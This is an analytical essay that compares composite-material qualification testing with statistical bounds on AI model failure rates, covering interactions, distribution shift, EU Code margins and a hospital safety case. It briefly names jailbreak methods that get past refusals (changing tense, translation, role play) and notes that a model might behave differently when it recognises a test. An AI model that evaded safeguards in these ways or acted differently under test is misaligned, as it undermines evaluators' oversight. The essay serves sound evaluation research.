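Many results from NASA's long exposures rest on only three coupons per material, site and date, and Dexter and Baker wish the programme had included more. Qualification tests for design values use larger samples from several batches. AI testers can run far more trials, but like coupons from a single batch, the trials are often less independent than they look. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. But if the prompts come in families of ten variants, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in a family, they are equivalent to only about 274 independent prompts by the usual approximation. The limit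 then rises to about 1.1%.

The fields differ most on the second requirement. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in deployment unless something links the two sets of inputs. A model could fail on the requests that are rare in the test and common in use. For composites, diffusion theory provides much of the link by predicting how much water a laminate will hold in a given climate. Engineers could check that prediction against NASA's racks and the 737 teardown. The link failed at the spoiler joints, where corrosion caused the damage. AI testers have no comparable theory of how changing a request changes the answer, so they depend much more on comparisons with real use after release.

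Generalising beyond the tested items is also easier to justify for a laminate than for an AI model, because softer resin gives the fibres less support whatever coupon the laboratory used. A model may have learned to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm, and attackers have succeeded by changing the tense, translating a request or setting it in a role play. Kaur therefore wants testers to report the difference between a model's results on known attacks and on new ones. Public test sets make that difference harder to see because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Kaur suggests that independent bodies restrict access to some prompts so that developers cannot train on them.

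## Can separately measured effects be combined into one bound?

A hospital that has measured the effects of long records and of tools separately may want to multiply the two factors to estimate their combined effect. NCAMP's tests show whether this works for heat and moisture, because they include coupons that were hot and dry as well as hot and wet. The table gives the mean strength of a carbon-epoxy laminate pulled at right angles to its fibres, based on about 60 coupons in each condition.

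| Temperature | Dry (ksi) | Wet (ksi) | Moisture factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 9.890 | Not tested | |
| 180°F | 9.048 | 5.303 | 0.586 |
| 250°F | 7.728 | 3.623 | 0.469 |

If moisture had the same effect at every temperature, the wet laminate's strength at 250°F would be 7.728 × 0.586 = 4.53 ksi, which is 25% more than the laboratory measured.

The same calculation overestimates all ten strength measures that Chavez-Salas and Castillo report for both wet and dry conditions at the two higher temperatures. These are five of them.

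| Strength measure | Moisture factor at 180°F | Moisture factor at 250°F | Predicted at 250°F wet (ksi) | Measured (ksi) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension along the fibres | 0.96 | 0.90 | 521.9 | 489.7 | 7% |
| Compression across the fibres | 0.84 | 0.70 | 19.3 | 16.0 | 21% |
| Tension across the fibres | 0.59 | 0.47 | 4.53 | 3.62 | 25% |
| Compression along the fibres | 0.96 | 0.73 | 262.4 | 199.5 | 32% |
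| Shear at the onset of permanent deformation | 0.93 | 0.58 | 4.65 | 2.87 | 62% |

A factor measured in milder conditions can be misleading in harsher ones. Moisture reduces compressive strength along the fibres by only 4% at 180°F, but by 27% at 250°F, which is close to the softening range of the wet resin. An engineer who tested only at 180°F might decide to ignore moisture.

Adding the losses instead of multiplying the factors still overestimates strength. It gives 3.98 ksi for tension across the fibres, which is 10% too high, and its estimate for compression along them is 31% too high. Multiplication is exact only if the engineer measures the moisture factor at the temperature of interest. At 250°F, heat alone leaves 0.781 of the strength, and multiplying this by the moisture factor at that temperature, 0.469, gives the correct combined factor of 0.366. But the engineer has to test hot,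 wet coupons to measure the 0.469, and that test already measures the combined effect directly. In its first circular on composites, the FAA accordingly asked for experimental evidence that allowables hold "in the most critical environment".

### Studies that vary several conditions of AI use

A factorial study tests combinations of conditions, so it can show whether one changes the effect of another. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, crosses three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, which makes 27 combinations. It measures the interaction as

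interaction = actual result − (baseline + sum of the separate effects)

A negative value means the combination does more damage than predicted from the separate effects. The paper calls this value a three-way interaction, but it also includes the interactions between pairs, which the usual statistical definition excludes.

The closest match to a hot-wet test would cross context length, tools and number of turns on the same requests, but published studies tend to vary only some of these. Hadeliya and colleagues varied the length, type and position of padding, but every model had tools. They note that their results differ markedly from earlier ones for models without tools. The difference suggests that tools and padding interact, but it could have other causes. Gupta and colleagues crossed three settings (chat, tools, and tools with jailbreak-style wording) with three versions of the operator's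 instructions, but not with context length. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) crossed the length of a conversation with its type, using yes-or-no questions, and found that the effects depended on both.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* shows how easily the effects of tool use and longer context can be confused. Among requests that a model refused without tools, it failed to refuse more often as it made more tool calls. Each call also adds text, so the increase could come from the tools, the longer context or both. The model also determines how many calls it makes, so the requests that lead to many calls may differ from the rest. Testers could separate the effects with four versions of each request: with and without tools, and with and without the text the tools would have returned.

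#### Evidence for interactions

*SameFact* (2026) provides a clear example of interaction. It measured how sensitive six models' first actions were to safety facts, and gave each model the same facts under two settings of each of two features, which it calls choice and frame. The table, based on the published sensitivities, shows the percentage-point change in sensitivity when the choice feature changed from one setting to the other.

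| Model | Change in one frame | Change in the other frame | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +19.1 | +7.0 | +12.1 |
| Mistral | +9.7 | −18.3 | +28.0 |
| Gemma | +3.1 | −15.8 | +18.9 |
| GLM | +10.4 | −3.0 | +13.4 |
| DeepSeek | +8.3 | +32.4 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax | +7.7 | −8.5 | +16.2 |

A tester who used only one frame would find that the change made every model more sensitive to the facts, but in the other frame it made four of the six less sensitive. The interaction also has the opposite sign in DeepSeek, whereas heat worsened the effect of moisture in all ten strength measures.

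Interactions can also make a combined effect smaller than expected. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested agents that translate mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A search tool raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The gain was 12.4 points when the agent lacked full feedback from the Lean compiler, but only 1.2 points when it had that feedback, because the compiler already supplied much of the same information.

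The effect of a condition may also depend on the type of failure. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios against an adaptive attacker with limits of four and ten turns. The higher limit raised the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%, mainly through errors that accumulated over several steps, but the rate of "objective drift" stayed at 62.9%.

#### Evidence that effects can simply add up

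*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on a question-answering benchmark, using a small model with 8 billion parameters. The sum of the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores. The researchers then predicted each combination's score from the other 31. In this test, the sum explained 87% of the variation, while a formula with an extra term for each pair of components explained 75%. They conclude that practitioners can assess each component independently.

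That is the best evidence here for combining separate measurements, but it comes from tests of one model's ability, and a safety case needs more than a good average prediction. The formula with pairs also had to estimate 16 values from 32 results, so it may have predicted badly because it had too little data, and two components could still interact.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested workplace agents for an interaction between what it calls distance and whether the instructions stated a safety check, and did not find one. It compared two levels of distance. A negative interaction would mean that distance mattered more when the check was unstated. The estimate was −2.0 percentage points, with an interval from −4.9 to +0.9, so the true interaction may be zero or nearly −5 points. For an agent that is meant to fail once in 1,000 requests, an extra 5 points would mean 50 more failures per 1,000.

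For rare failures, the choice between adding and multiplying also matters. Suppose the hospital assistant fails on 0.1% of short requests, 0.5% of requests with long records and 0.3% of requests with tools. For requests with both long records and tools, adding the increases gives a failure rate of 0.7%, while multiplying the ratios gives 1.5%. An analyst can therefore find no interaction on one scale and a large one on the other, so a safety case has to state which rule it uses.

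### Using a factor measured on another model

Splitting a task made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less sycophantic, so a factor measured on one model may adjust another model's result in the wrong direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that testing each scaffold configuration is a minimum requirement.

A developer might try to avoid some of this testing by using the worst factor found in any model so far. Composite analysts who do not know the shape of the distribution can similarly use the lowest result as a B-basis value, but only with at least 29 coupons. They need 29 because, if 10% of the material were weaker than some value, the chance that all 29 coupons would be stronger is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

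By the same reasoning, a developer who has measured a factor on 29 models can be 95% confident that at least 90% of models have a factor no worse than the worst one observed. With the six models in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the confidence is only 47%. Both figures assume that the models are independent draws from the same population as the next one. Many models share training data or methods, so 29 models would provide less information than 29 coupons. A new training method could also produce a model unlike any of them.

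### How many combinations would testers need?

A full design for eight conditions with three levels each, such as short, medium and long for context length, has 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Testers need far fewer combinations if they accept less information.

| Purpose | Combinations | Prompts, at 300 per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Vary one condition at a time from the baseline | 17 | 5,100 |
| Include every pair of levels at least once | 27 (shorter lists exist) | 8,100 |
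| Estimate every interaction between two conditions | At least 129 | 38,700 |
| Test every combination | 6,561 | 1,968,300 |

The 129 values are one baseline, two effects for each of the eight conditions, and four interactions for each of the 28 pairs of conditions. The prompt totals are for a single model and, if there were no failures, would support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate for each combination.

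Testers can build the list of 27 combinations by numbering the levels of each condition 0, 1 and 2, with 2 as the most severe. They use every combination of context length (a), tools (b) and permissions (c), and calculate the levels of the other five conditions as a + b, a + c, b + c, a + 2b and a + b + c, subtracting 3 from any result above 2 until it is 0, 1 or 2. For any two conditions, each of the nine pairs of levels then appears in three of the 27 combinations, and so in 900 of the 8,100 prompts.

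This list's weakness is that it omits some combinations of three conditions. Suppose the level for number of turns is the sum of the levels for context length and tools, wrapping back to 0 after 2. When context length and tools are both at level 2, their sum is 4, which wraps to 1, so the list never combines the longest context, the most tools and the longest conversation. Testers can add that combination by hand, as engineers would with a known critical environment. But they may not know which combinations are critical, because the most severe settings are not always the most dangerous, as DeepSeek-V3.1's results with moderate padding showed.

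*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a partial design to study systems that look up documents before answering. It varied eight parts of the software across 167 configurations, which was enough to estimate the effect of each part and the interactions for all 28 pairs. One interaction, between query augmentation and an "agentic gate", was clearly significant. However, each cell had between one and seven configurations, so some of the interaction estimates are much less precise than others. Interactions among three or more parts could still affect the results.

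### A bound that does not depend on the factors

Testers can also set a limit on the failure rate without estimating any factor, if they can limit how much the mix of inputs changes. Let q(x) be how often input x appears in the test, p(x) how often it appears in use, and h(x) the probability that the model fails on it. If no input is more than Γ times as frequent in use as in testing, then

failure rate in use = Σ p(x)h(x) ≤ Σ Γq(x)h(x) = Γ × tested failure rate

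If the failure rate in testing is 0.1% and Γ = 5, the failure rate in use is at most 0.5%. This bound assumes that the model is as likely to fail on a given input in use as in the test, which could be false if the model can tell when it is being tested. It requires no assumption about why the model fails or how the conditions interact.

A similar argument applies to groups of inputs. If a group makes up at least a share α of the test inputs, its failure rate is at most the tested rate divided by α, because the group cannot contain more failures than the whole test. For a tested rate of 0.1%, the limits are as follows.

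| Group's share of test inputs | Highest possible failure rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

This bound covers every group of a given size at once, including groups that nobody thought to name. To calculate it, testers would have to use the upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate. By Kaur's figures, about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure support a limit of 0.1%. Those prompts would also support a limit of 10% for every group that makes up at least 1% of the inputs. Lowering the limit for those groups from 10% to 1% would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

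Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation study such worst cases and train models to limit the loss they cause. In finance, expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst α of cases. This average is often well below the simple limit in the table, which assumes that all the failures fall in one group. If the model fails 0.1% of the time on every request, each group has a failure rate of 0.1%. If it always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others, a group with 1% of the inputs could have a failure rate of 10%.

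Testers can distinguish these cases by running each prompt many times. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 harmful prompts. The test flagged four prompts for producing a response worse than a standard refusal. On one of these, the safeguards failed in about half of the samples. Users who sent requests like that one would have seen a far higher failure rate than the average.

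#### Inputs missing from the test

For an input that never appears in the test, q(x) is zero, so no finite Γ satisfies the condition. The model could fail on that input every time without affecting the tested rate. If a share β of the requests in use is of a kind missing from the test, and Γ applies to the rest, the bound becomes

failure rate in use ≤ Γ × tested failure rate + β

With Γ = 5, a tested rate of 0.1% and β = 2%, the limit is 2.5%. Most of that comes from the untested requests, so a larger test of the same kind would barely lower the limit. The operator would do better to add those requests to the test or have the software refuse them.

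This is also why separate measurements alone cannot bound a combined effect. If testers try long records without tools, and tools with short records, they never test a request with both. Such requests belong to β, and the two measured factors do not bound their failure rate. The testers could add the assumption that the factors multiply, but that assumption turned out to be wrong for heat and moisture.

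Γ is hard to estimate even when every kind of request appears in the test. Almost every long prompt is unique, so testers can't compare the frequencies of individual prompts. They have to compare groups, such as languages or ranges of length, and assume that the requests within each group are similar in testing and in use. Γ also grows quickly with the number of conditions. If eight conditions vary independently, and each has a level that is twice as common in use as in testing, the combination of those levels is 2⁸ = 256 times as common in use. For a tested rate of 0.1%, the limit would then be 25.6%.

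### Between the tested points

Testers can try only a few context lengths, so they also need to know what happens between them. Engineers face the same problem with temperature. For dry coupons pulled at right angles to their fibres, a straight line between the results at 70°F and 250°F predicts 8.57 ksi at 180°F. The laboratory measured 9.05 ksi, so the estimate is safe, at about 5% too low. But extending a line from the 70°F and 180°F results to 250°F predicts 8.51 ksi, which is unsafe because it is 10% too high.

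The difference comes from the shape of the curve. As the resin approaches its softening range, it loses strength faster with each additional degree, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies below it and underestimates the strength. Once the resin is well into that range, the loss may slow again, and a line across the range could overestimate the strength. Engineers can interpolate with some confidence below the softening range because they know what happens to the resin there and can measure where the range begins.

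AI testers would not need to know the exact shape. If they had good reason to think that the failure rate never falls as context length increases, the rate at the longer of two tested lengths would be an upper limit for everything in between. Another possibility is a limit on how quickly the rate can change. If it changes by at most L per token, and two tested points are d tokens apart with failure rates r₁ and r₂, then

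highest possible rate between them = (r₁ + r₂ + Ld) / 2

For example, suppose the failure rate is 1% at 100,000 tokens and 2% at 200,000, and it can change by at most 1 percentage point per 10,000 tokens. The failure rate between the two lengths could then be as high as 6.5%. Testing every 10,000 tokens would lower this bound considerably, but calculating it would still require knowing how fast the rate can change.

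The evidence so far does not support either assumption in general, because context length has irregular effects. For example, Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose to nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of padding but was lower again at 800,000. Testing only the shortest and longest contexts would have missed the peak.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found a more regular pattern when it measured agents' safety after between 0 and 20 earlier interactions. One model's safety rate rose from 59.1% with no earlier interactions to 78.8% after 10, then levelled off at about 80%. Two other models also became safer and then levelled off, although one dipped slightly along the way. A straight line drawn between the results at 0 and 20 interactions would have underestimated safety for most of the range.

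However, when the researchers blanked out the earlier requests, the first model's safety rate fell from 59.6% to 53.3% after one interaction, then rose to 70.4% after 20. A straight line between the end points would give 60.1% after one interaction. The content of the earlier interactions therefore changed the shape of the curve as well as its height.

Testers could justify interpolation more easily if they understood how a condition affects the model. The operator can sometimes design the software so that this is known. Suppose the software passes only the latest 50,000 tokens to the model and adds no summary of the earlier text. The model then receives the same input from a 100,000-token conversation as from a 500,000-token one with the same last 50,000 tokens, so the operator doesn't need to test the longer one separately. For other conditions, testers could measure one model at many closely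 spaced points, then recheck a few of them after each update. If those results changed, they would have to measure the whole curve again. Interpolation isn't possible for conditions that have no intermediate points, such as whether the model is given a search tool or a payment tool.

Random sampling can avoid the problem for conditions measured on a scale. Testers can choose lengths at random between 0 and 200,000 tokens instead of testing three fixed lengths. Any range of 20,000 tokens then contains about 10% of the tests. If 3,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% overall and about 1% for any such range, even if the rate varies unpredictably within it. A narrower range could still have a higher rate.

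The same method works for combinations, because tests built from stored conversations reproduce those that occur in service and nobody has to choose which to include. The limits are tight for common combinations but weak for rare ones, so testers still need separate tests for the rare combinations that an attacker might choose.

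## How could measured factors be used in deciding whether to deploy?

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to promise a margin for what their tests miss. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for them to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Its drafters expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The chapter doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a wrong dose from a hospital's AI assistant, but the problem of choosing a margin is the same.

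### The margin in the EU Code

Companies that sign the Code sort each risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They have to include a safety margin in that decision. It must be "appropriate" for the risk and take into account:

- changes in the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the test;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that did not bring out everything the model can do, or the poor accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
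- safeguards that people or models might get round or switch off.

The Code gives no figure for the margin and no method of calculating one. Companies may even express the risk itself in words such as "moderate". But they must describe the margin in a report to the European AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for release would no longer hold.

The rules on test conditions are more specific. Companies must match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools, based on the products they plan and those they know people have built on similar models. Their tests must also have what the European Commission calls external validity, meaning that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can help to show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world, but it does not have to measure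 how much each difference changes the result.

A company could still derive its margin from measurements. For dangerous capabilities, the factor should raise the test score, whereas a knockdown lowers it, because better software in deployment may make a model more capable than it was in the test. In LOCA-bench, for example, a different way of calling tools multiplied Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on long tasks by 1.45. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and finds that customers' software multiplies scores by up to 1.45. The company should then act when the model scores 50/1.45, or about 34%, in the company's own tests.

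### Margins in developers' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for managing the most serious risks from their models. Google DeepMind's reached version 3.0 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, both of which are also steps in the Code. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, provides for Risk Reports and their review by outside experts.

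Outside assessments suggest that developers have mostly chosen their margins by judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Calculating a margin requires a stated limit, but every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

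The scores predate the 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they cover written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. Commentary on particular frameworks raises some of the same concerns. AI Lab Watch's April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the sections on safeguards for generally leaving out the level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the Risk Reports improve transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting".

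OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can leave a margin without giving it a numerical value. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. A company leaves some margin when it acts on a danger it cannot rule out, before any test has confirmed it. But the size of that margin depends on how much evidence its experts need before they rule the danger out.

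### Lowering the accepted score

A measured factor can replace some of that judgement. The simplest way is to demand a better result in the baseline test, much as an aircraft designer compares stresses with a hot-wet allowable after testing a dry structure. If L is the highest acceptable failure rate in deployment and F is the upper limit on the ratio of failures, then

accepted baseline failure rate = L / F

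If the hospital's limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and long records multiply the failure rate by at most 5, the assistant may fail on no more than 1 in 5,000 short questions.

This method can require more prompts than testing the deployment condition directly. A tester needs about 3/p prompts without a failure to support a limit of p on the failure rate. Supporting a limit of 1 in 5,000 at baseline therefore takes about 15,000 short questions, while testing the long records directly, against a limit of 1 in 1,000, would take only 3,000 prompts. The baseline test needs F times as many prompts as the direct test, on top of those used to measure F, so the method saves money only if a test in the deployment condition costs more than F times as much as one at baseline. That is true of a wing that would take years to soak, but it may not be true of a long record, which a tester can add to a prompt in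 seconds.

Lowering the accepted score makes more sense when the test condition involves people, because recruiting a patient may cost a hundred times as much as running a prompt. Even then, the method works only if a better baseline score means fewer failures in deployment. The models that Bean and colleagues tested already named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time on their own. Raising that to 99% might do little for a user who leaves out the main symptom or ignores the right suggestion. A hospital that applied the measured factor to the better model would then expect an improvement that might not occur.

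### Testing the finished product

Most AI deployment conditions are easy to impose, so an operator can often test the whole system under them, which aircraft makers can rarely do with a whole aircraft. A law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts of up to 80,000 tokens can run 3,000 such contracts through the software its lawyers will use. If reviewers find no dangerous omission, the failure rate for contracts of that kind is at most about 0.1%. If they find one, the firm needs to test about 4,700 contracts in total to support the same limit.

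The firm does not need a factor for this decision, but the developer of the underlying model might, because it cannot run a large test on every customer's product. It could measure factors for a range of scaffolds on a small set of prompts, then run the full test on the scaffolds that do worst. Aircraft engineers similarly use coupon tests to choose the critical environment for a larger structure.

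Factors are also useful for checking updates. About 600 independent prompts in each set-up would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one map-reduce caused in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. An operator could run this check on every new version and repeat the large test only if the factor had changed. The check would be much less sensitive for a model that rarely fails, unless the prompts were hard enough to cause failures at baseline.

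### Forbidding the condition

An operator can also avoid using the model in conditions where it performs badly, as engineers do when they set a maximum operating temperature for a composite. The operator can use measured failure rates to decide where to set the limit. These are invented figures for the hospital assistant.

| Length of record (tokens) | Share of requests | Upper limit on failure rate |
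|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 70% | 0.03% |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 20% | 0.06% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 10% | 0.30% |

The average is 0.063%, which is within the hospital's limit of 0.1%. But patients with the longest records, who are often the sickest, face a rate three times the limit. A cap of 50,000 tokens would bring every group within the limit and would send one request in ten to a pharmacist instead.

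Access to tools can be limited in the same way. If a bank's assistant breaks transfer rules when it can move money, the bank might allow it only to look up balances. These limits define an operational design domain for the product. The Code also allows them, since a company that finds a risk unacceptable can restrict how customers use the model or withhold it.

People may respond to a limit in ways that create a new problem. Maintenance workers ignored the no-step zone on the 737 stabiliser. Hospital staff could not ignore a length cap enforced by software, but they could meet it by pasting in only half of a long record, which might leave out the patient's allergies. The shortened record would be more dangerous than the full one. The hospital would need to check what staff send after the cap takes effect, and perhaps have the software fetch the record directly.

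### Protecting against the condition

Paint shields a laminate from ultraviolet light, so the laminate does not have to withstand it. The equivalent for an AI model is a safeguard that still works when a deployment condition has changed the model's behaviour. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built one for robot arms controlled by a language model that writes and runs programs. An arm had to move an object without touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle.

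The prompt already included an instruction to avoid the obstacle, but an attempt can take hundreds of steps, each adding text or images. By the time the arm gets near the bottle, the instruction may be tens of thousands of tokens back. Xu and colleagues therefore stored the obstacle's position outside the conversation, where a separate program uses it to check each route the model proposes. If the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, the program rejects the route and the model has to plan again. Similar rules apply to how the gripper approaches an object with an obstacle beside it.

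The results for GPT-6 Astra come from 320 simulated attempts per set-up. Any obstacle movement of more than 1 mm counted as a collision.

| Set-up | Task completed | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Same agent with the outside checks | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The checks cut the collision rate by a factor of eight, from 65.6% to 8.1%. On a real arm with an older model, GPT-5.5, the share of attempts without a collision rose from 45.0% to 82.5%, but each set-up had only 40 attempts.

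It is unclear how much of the original problem came from the growing context. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that long contexts weaken instructions, but they did not compare short and long attempts. Some of their results point to another cause. When the obstacle stood close to the target, giving Astra its stored skills lowered the share of collision-free attempts from 50.6% to 19.4%, which they attribute to the agent replaying movements it had learned without obstacles. An outside check can help in either case, so an operator can use one without knowing the cause.

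The operator still has to measure how well the protection works. Checking only routes reduced Astra's collision rate to 20.0%, and checking only grasping reduced it to 50.6%. With both checks the rate was 8.1%, whereas multiplying the two effects predicts 15.4% and adding them predicts 5.0%. Engineers could also derive another margin, the clearance, from measurements. For instance, if an obstacle's estimated position could be wrong by 3 cm and the arm could stray 2 cm from its route, the clearance would have to be at least 5 cm.

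The hospital could protect patients in the same way by keeping their allergies in a database and having a program check every proposed prescription against it. The program would give the same result after 100,000 tokens as after 100. It could not check whether the assistant had spoken sensibly to a suicidal patient, because nobody can reduce that to a rule as simple as a distance or a list of drugs. It would also fail if the allergy list were out of date, much like the DC-10 rudder without its lightning strap.

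### A safety case for one product

A narrow version of the hospital assistant shows how these methods could fit into one argument. Staff choose a patient and a drug from menus, the assistant reads the record and drafts a dose, and a pharmacist checks the draft. The hospital claims that over the next three months, at most 1 in 1,000 drafts will reach the pharmacist with an unsafe dose. All figures in this example are invented.

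Failures on ordinary cases are too rare to give a usable ratio, so the hospital measures its factors on 2,000 difficult cases. Given a short, tidy record and no tools, the model fails on 2% of them.

| Condition | Limit in use | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Long records | 50,000 tokens | 2.5 |
| Tools | Read-only access to the patient's file | 1.5 |
| Abbreviated or incomplete notes | None | 2 |
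| All three together | As above | 10 |

Multiplying the separate factors would have given 7.5, so the combination does more damage than expected. The hospital could multiply a baseline limit of 0.01% by the factor of 10, but the result would be 0.1%, which is the whole allowance. The calculation would also assume that the factor is the same for ordinary cases as for difficult ones. Instead, the hospital replays 6,000 past prescribing decisions through the finished product, with the complete records and tools. The graders find no unsafe dose, which supports an upper limit of 0.05%.

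Use may still differ from this test. The mix of cases will change with the seasons, so the hospital assumes that no kind of case will become more than 1.5 times as common as it was in the test. Some records may also be of a kind that the test did not include, such as scanned handwriting. The software turns away those it recognises, and an audit of 15,000 records that it accepted finds no untested kinds, so they make up at most 0.02% of requests. If the assistant failed on every one of those, the bound on the failure rate in use would be

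1.5 × 0.05% + 0.02% = 0.095%

This is only just within the claim. Each of the two measured limits has 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

The argument also relies on the graders catching unsafe doses. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems have no stable ground truth, and pharmacists can disagree about a dose. If the graders miss a fifth of unsafe doses, the test supports a limit of 0.0625%, and the total rises to 0.114%. The hospital would then have to replay 7,500 cases instead of 6,000. It could estimate how many errors its graders miss by slipping some deliberately wrong drafts into the test.

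After release, pharmacists score a random sample of 1,000 drafts each week, and the hospital suspends the assistant if they find four or more unsafe doses. If the true rate of unsafe doses were 0.1%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2% of weeks. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the hospital would have a 73% chance of noticing each week. The hospital must also revisit the argument if the developer updates the model, if the record system changes, or if any kind of case becomes more than 1.5 times as common. In the reports required by the Code, developers would list such events as conditions under which the justification no longer holds.

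### Would a number give false confidence?

A bound of 0.095% looks more precise than the reasoning behind it justifies. The hospital measured the 0.05% and the 0.02%, but it chose the factor of 1.5. With a factor of 1.7, the total would be 0.105% and the claim would fail. A manager who wants to launch the product has an obvious reason to prefer 1.5. Anyone who sees only the final figure may also forget that it assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as on the wards.

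The calculation also does not determine whether one unsafe draft in 1,000 is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues describe that decision as partly moral. In mature fields, engineers can sometimes look up a threshold in a standard that legislators have approved, but the researchers do not expect this to be possible for general-purpose AI. A precise failure rate could make a choice about patients' safety look purely technical.

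A developer that leaves out the number is still choosing a margin, though. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that states no tolerance sets one implicitly through the safeguards it picks, and outsiders then find the tolerance difficult to examine. Stating the factor lets readers challenge it in ways they can't if the margin is described only as "appropriate". A reviewer who thinks the hospital's factor of 1.5 should be 3 can recalculate the bound as 0.17% and reject the claim. If next year's safety case uses 1.2, anyone who compares the two documents can ask why the factor changed.

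That reply assumes reviewers can see the figures. Under the Code, companies send details of their margins to the AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The reply also assumes the operator can put a limit on the untested requests. The hospital can do so because staff choose from menus and the software refuses unfamiliar records. A public chat assistant accepts almost any request. Its developer could still report the factors it has measured, but a single overall bound would be little more than a guess.
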